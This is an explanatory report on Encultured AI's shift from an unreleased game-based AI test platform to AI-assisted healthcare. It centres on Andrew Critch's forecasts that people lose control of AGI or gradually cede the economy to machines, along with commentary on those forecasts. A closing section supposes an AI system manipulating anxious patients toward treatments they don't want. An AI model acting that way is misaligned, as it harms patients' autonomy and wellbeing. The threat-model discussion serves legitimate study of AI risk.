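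VCBacked's *Encultured AI* (2023), an entry in a database of startups, puts the company's total funding at $4.1 million. It lists the latest round as a March 2023 Series A, which is usually a startup's first large round after its seed money. The entry lists no investors and cites no filing, and no company statement confirms the amount. At $200,000 a year per employee, $4.1 million would pay ten people for about two years. That could cover a prototype and perhaps a small game, but online worlds also need servers, support staff and a steady supply of new content.

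There is no sign that the company ever released the game or published a prototype or a description of how it would play. Two years after the announcement, a reader noticed that the company had moved to healthcare and asked Critch for a post-mortem. The reader also asked whether another team should take up the idea, either in outline or using Encultured's designs and prototypes. The reader assumed that prototypes existed, but the question is not evidence that they did. No reply appears in the thread. LessWrong's page about the company, last updated in December 2024, lists only the four posts from 2022 and still gives the test platform as the main strategy.

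The critic who expected the founders to give up was right that they would, but nobody outside the company can check the timing. If the database is correct, Encultured was still raising money seven months after the announcement. The founders may have found the game too hard, run short of money or seen a better opportunity. Without a post-mortem, other researchers can't tell whether the fun test failed or nobody ran it.

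Other groups have put AI agents into shared game worlds, mostly Minecraft or similar games. EleutherAI's *Alignment MineTest* describes an early-stage project that uses an open-source game of this type to work toward AI systems that let their operators correct them or shut them down. In Microsoft Research's *Minecraft Collaborative Quest Completion Study* (2024), a person and two characters run by language models work together on a quest. Best of AI's *These AI Minecraft characters did weirdly human stuff all on their own* (2024) reports that agents made by the startup Altera developed jobs, memes, tax reforms and a religion without further human input. Microsoft's study is the closest to Encultured's plan because it includes a human player, but a single quest is too short to show whether an AI system changes a community's customs. Altera's agents had longer to form customs, but no humans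 played with them, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would spoil the game for people.

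## The move to healthcare and what the company does now

Encultured AI had moved into healthcare by the middle of 2024. In December 2023, SCAI's biography of Critch called him the company's chief executive and did not mention medicine, but it was too short to show that the move had not yet begun. By about July 2024, people on an internet forum were making fun of the new plan. One of them, Sailor Sega Saturn, quoted parts of the company's blog, and outsiders now have to rely on those quotations for the founders' explanation.

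In the quoted passages, the founders wrote that they had come to see healthcare as "a likely next step for us after gaming". That fits their 2022 ranking, which put healthcare just behind games, but it doesn't explain why they left gaming without releasing a game. Another forum user asked what the company had worked on in those years, and nobody in the thread could find out.

The blog also gave a goal for 2027 and beyond, "artificial general healthcare", meaning technology that can repair damage to cells, organs, people and perhaps groups of people. The founders thought the theory needed to treat an autoimmune disorder, in which the body's defenses attack its own tissue, might resemble the theory needed to repair a political breakdown, though they didn't expect to be able to control systems that large. The goal extends their earlier interest in health at several scales and has the same problem,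 because voters don't agree on what a healthy country is in the way that doctors mostly agree on what a healthy joint is.

### Helping patients with their records

The service was much more modest. In October 2024, a reader who found the company's website vague asked for an example. Critch replied that a patient can hire the company to collect their medical records in one place, research a health question and prepare good questions for a doctor's appointment. The staff build and use AI tools as they go, but they don't train AI on sensitive patient data. Afterwards the patient can delete the data or come back for more research. Critch compared the company to PicnicHealth, but said that PicnicHealth matches patients with clinical trials, while his company did more general research and advocacy.

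Suppose a man takes drugs prescribed by two specialists who don't share records, and he starts to feel dizzy. The company would combine their records, look for research on whether the drugs interact, and give him a few specific questions for his next appointment. His doctor would still decide what to do.

The 2024 service gave up training data, which avoided much of the privacy problem that had deterred the founders from entering healthcare in 2022. This made the service easier to offer, but less useful for AI research than the founders had once wanted a product to be.

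Encultured AI took a while to settle on a name. Its *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* lists seven names the company was trying out in advertisements. The most common were HealthcareAgents, BayesMed and Encultured, and the rarer ones included CureWith and MedThrough. The advertisements all led to the same waitlist, which offered advocacy for patients and support for clinicians, mostly in the United States. The form is undated and doesn't show how many people signed up.

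The company began trading as HealthcareAgents. In an undated application form for a business development manager, it called itself "still a small start-up" and gave Berkeley as its main office. The job would involve researching health questions, and the form invited applicants to send in a critique of the statistics in a published research paper.

The company soon had competitors. Axios (2025) reported in August that several startups were pitching AI patient advocates built on medical records, and that venture capitalists were investing millions in such services. Any of them could give a patient real help, but Critch had a much larger reason for being in the business.

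### Two routes to extinction

Critch explained the move to healthcare on October 12, 2024, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He started with a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. He gave it a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2025 and an 80 percent chance before the end of 2029. He based this on years of studying AI and over a decade of private forecasting practice, and he didn't expect debate to change his mind.

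Nathan Labenz (2026) said in *AMA Part 1*, a January episode of his AI podcast, that the best coding model might already count as AGI for software but not in general. By December 2026, AI had proved famous open conjectures and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so Critch's 2029 date looked much less bold than it had two years earlier.

He put the chance that humanity survives the development of AI at 15 percent. He saw a 35 percent chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems in a way that led to extinction, and he placed 28 of those 35 percentage points before 2030. He saw an additional 50 percent chance that people would keep control at first and then gradually hand the Earth over to AI. He expected this handover to become irreversible most likely in the 2030s, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

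The second danger can only affect a world that has escaped the first, so its probability in such a world is higher than 50 percent. Out of 100 possible futures, 35 end in an early loss of control, and 50 of the remaining 65, or about 77 percent, end in the slower way.

This arithmetic explains much about how Critch spends his time. Eliminating the first danger, with the second still at 77 percent, would raise the chance of survival from 15 to just 23 percent, while eliminating only the second would raise it to 65 percent. But Critch didn't show how he arrived at his estimate for either danger, and the comparison leaves out how much one person can do about each.

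### Industrial dehumanization and successionism

Critch calls the slower process industrial dehumanization. Companies automate one industry after another until the automated industries can sustain an economy without people, much as in his 2021 story about the production web. Pollution, exhausted resources or war then kill the people who are left.

He divides the economy in two. The "machine economy" contains the industries needed to build and maintain machines: mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The "human economy" contains those that serve people but not machines, such as healthcare, farming, education, entertainment and care for the environment. In industrial dehumanization, the machine economy grows while the human economy declines.

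Competition drove events in the 2021 story. In 2024 Critch added a motive he calls successionism, the acceptance that machines will replace humanity and people will die out within our lifetimes. He says some successionists care more about their own goals or group than about everyone else, while others are fixated on the short term or think humanity deserves to die for what it has done to other species. He also describes people who would sacrifice humanity for a future of enhanced or artificial beings, people who might come to find it beautiful to die for an AI they love, and people who see AI systems as humanity's children and think parents should make way.

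He expects between 1 and 10 percent of people to go along with industrial dehumanization, gaining power from it until machines replace them too. He estimates that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, already accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. He bases this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues. They were not a random sample, and people sometimes say things they would not act on, so these conversations are weak evidence about developers in general and weaker evidence about everyone else.

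The list of motives is also broader than the definition. By definition, a successionist foresees human extinction and accepts it, but Critch's example of short-sightedness is an oil executive who ignores global warming and may never have thought about extinction. Better information might change the mind of someone who is merely short-sighted, but people who want humanity gone already have that information.

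Successionism is the reason Critch doesn't think obedient AI would be enough. If the owner of an automated mining company told its AI to double production, whatever this did to the local drinking water, a perfectly obedient system would do it. Most AI safety research is meant to make systems do what their users or creators want, which wouldn't help here because the owner is the problem. A system that cared about people in general might refuse, but it wouldn't be simply obedient.

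### Why a healthcare company might help

Critch named three things that could hold successionism back: social movements that celebrate humanity, government requirements for human involvement in industry, and businesses that strengthen the human economy. He focused on the third because he thought his readers in the effective altruism movement neglected it, and because successful businesses would have their own reasons to support the other two.

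A hospital chain, for example, loses its customers if people die out, while a steel company that sells to robot factories does not. The hospital chain therefore has a commercial reason to lobby for laws that keep people alive and well. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve it. Critch wants humanity to capture its regulators in the same way, as a special interest group competing with machines. He also wants the industries that serve people to gain enough from AI over about five years that people can keep pace. The plan depends on worldwide agreement to protect those industries permanently.

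Critch chose healthcare from among them for several reasons. It gives people more years of good health, which is worth having whatever happens with AI. It also gives "alignment" a practical meaning, since an AI system that helps a patient has to respect the patient's autonomy and get informed consent. He thought immunology could serve as a model for society, because an immune system protects the body without any one cell being in charge. He also hoped to begin research between 2027 and 2030 on extending human life.

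Geopolitics was still a reason to choose healthcare, as in 2022, but Critch had become warier of entertainment. He now thought that if the United States or China got much better at entertainment, the other might see the result as propaganda.

He explained why he didn't work full-time with AI labs or governments, even though he thought loss of control was both likely and close. He still spent a day or a day and a half each week on that problem, through writing, advocacy and philanthropy. But many more people had taken it up since he began, and he believed he was good at seeing about five years ahead, so he wanted to work on what would come next. The post doesn't list the earlier predictions that gave him this confidence. He also said he would find it rewarding to help people with their health even if humanity didn't survive.

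### The debate under the post

One reader doubted that the second danger was separate from the first. The reader argued that technology capable of killing everyone within a decade would make a slow industrial decline redundant, and that even if people solved the control problem, somebody might use that technology to kill everyone quickly, on purpose or by accident. Critch replied that the 35 percent included every loss of control, even any that happened through industry. He agreed that if everyone were dead by 2035, loss of control would be the most likely cause. The additional 50 percent covered slower extinctions, which could finish as late as 2050.

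This clarifies how the risks are counted but doesn't address sudden misuse. Critch's probabilities for the two dangers and for survival already add up to 100 percent. A terrorist who used an obedient AI system to design a plague would fit poorly into either category, unless the attack counts as armed conflict, so Critch seems to assign almost no probability to such cases.

The same reader asked how people without economic, political or military power could keep control of regulators. Critch answered that they couldn't. He said that keeping control almost by definition requires keeping some economic or political power, and that healthcare is one place where people still have it because they are its final customers.

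But customers have influence only while they can pay. If machines take over most jobs, patients will need income from investments or the government, and a hospital can't provide that by treating them well. The plan therefore makes most sense early, while people still have the power to pass laws that will hold when they have less.

Other readers thought machines would outgrow everything else. Suppose the industries that serve people and those that serve machines start out the same size. If the first grow by 5 percent a year and the second double every year, the first will make up about 4 percent of the economy after five years. Hospitals could lose out without anyone attacking them, because the machine industries could outbid them for land, energy and materials. Someone replied that AI might run the hospitals too, and that Critch's distinction was about whom an industry serves. That is a fair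 reading of Critch, but an efficient hospital still needs electricity. Only limits on the machine industries would protect its supply, which is why the argument depends so heavily on the worldwide agreement.

It was also unclear what one company could contribute. One reader called the balance between industries that serve people and industries that serve AI "a suspiciously high level of abstraction" and expected that working out the details would reveal a flaw. Another never believed the theory of change and thought the post didn't make a full case for it.

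This criticism is the most damaging to the case for HealthcareAgents in particular. Healthcare was already an enormous industry with powerful lobbyists, and a small startup adds almost nothing to its political influence. The industry also lobbies mostly for things like higher payments, which do little to keep people in charge of the economy. Critch could answer that he wanted many such companies and hoped others would follow his example. He wrote that he would be content if only some of his bets succeeded.

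Another commenter questioned whether successionists matter as much as he thinks. The commenter argued that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's money and political power. If these people understood what was happening and agreed on a remedy, a small minority could hardly stop them. The commenter therefore suggested using AI to help people recognize the danger and work out which policies would prevent it.

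*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger (a former coauthor of Critch's) and others, describes a similar decline that doesn't require successionists. In their account, economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, the institutions have less reason to look after them. A government that no longer depends on workers' taxes, for instance, has less reason to listen to workers. The institutions can also weaken one another.

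If Kulveit and colleagues are right, changing every successionist's mind would not be enough, because ordinary people making sensible choices could still produce the outcome successionists want. Their argument partly supports Critch's interest in industries that depend on people. It also suggests that being useful to patients won't protect anybody for long if patients lose their income and their votes stop counting.

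### What remained of the test platform

The company kept its concern for looking after living beings when it moved from the game to healthcare. *Announcing Encultured AI* had also promised to keep the product useful for experiments, but there is no sign that the company kept the platform for safety researchers. HealthcareAgents offered services to patients and clinicians, and neither Critch's post nor the company's forms mention a testing environment, a benchmark or any way for outside researchers to run experiments.

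The company's staff could still learn something about AI safety from running a healthcare service. They might find that an AI system pushes anxious patients toward treatments they don't want, which is the kind of failure the founders had hoped to observe in the game. But they could not release patient records as freely as recordings of a game, and the company has not published any such findings. Without published findings, other researchers learn nothing from the company's experience, and its work is much the same as that of any careful health startup.

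### The company in 2026

The latest dated record of the company is a copy of Critch's website that Longterm Wiki saved on April 30, 2026. It lists Critch as full-time chief executive and cofounder of Encultured AI, HealthcareAgents and theMultiplicity.ai. Parts of the page are old, including a paragraph that begins "As of spring 2022", so other details may also have been out of date.

theMultiplicity.ai is a paid service that lets a user consult several AI models and compare their answers systematically. According to Labenz, who calls Critch a friend, Critch and his teammates built it in a matter of months. Labenz had seen some very positive reviews and thought it had become popular with a small group of people. He gave no number of users.

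In the same episode, Labenz described asking three AI models about his young son's cancer treatment. One tended to give strong opinions and another wrote long reports, and he found it useful to compare their answers. He didn't say he used theMultiplicity.ai for this, but his experience shows how such a product could grow out of work on health questions. However, if all three models have learned from the same flawed study, they may agree on the wrong answer, and a worried parent could take the agreement as confirmation.

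It is less clear who else runs the company. In October 2024 Critch wrote of "my cofounders Jaan Tallinn and Nick Hay" when describing HealthcareAgents. Tallinn helped create Skype and is a major donor to AI safety work. The 2022 announcements name only Critch and Hay as founders of Encultured AI, so Tallinn may have joined for the healthcare business. Critch's remark is the only evidence of that, and also the last dated mention of Hay's role. The company has published no figures for patients served, medical outcomes or revenue, and the only dated evidence of the healthcare service in 2026 is its name on Critch's website.
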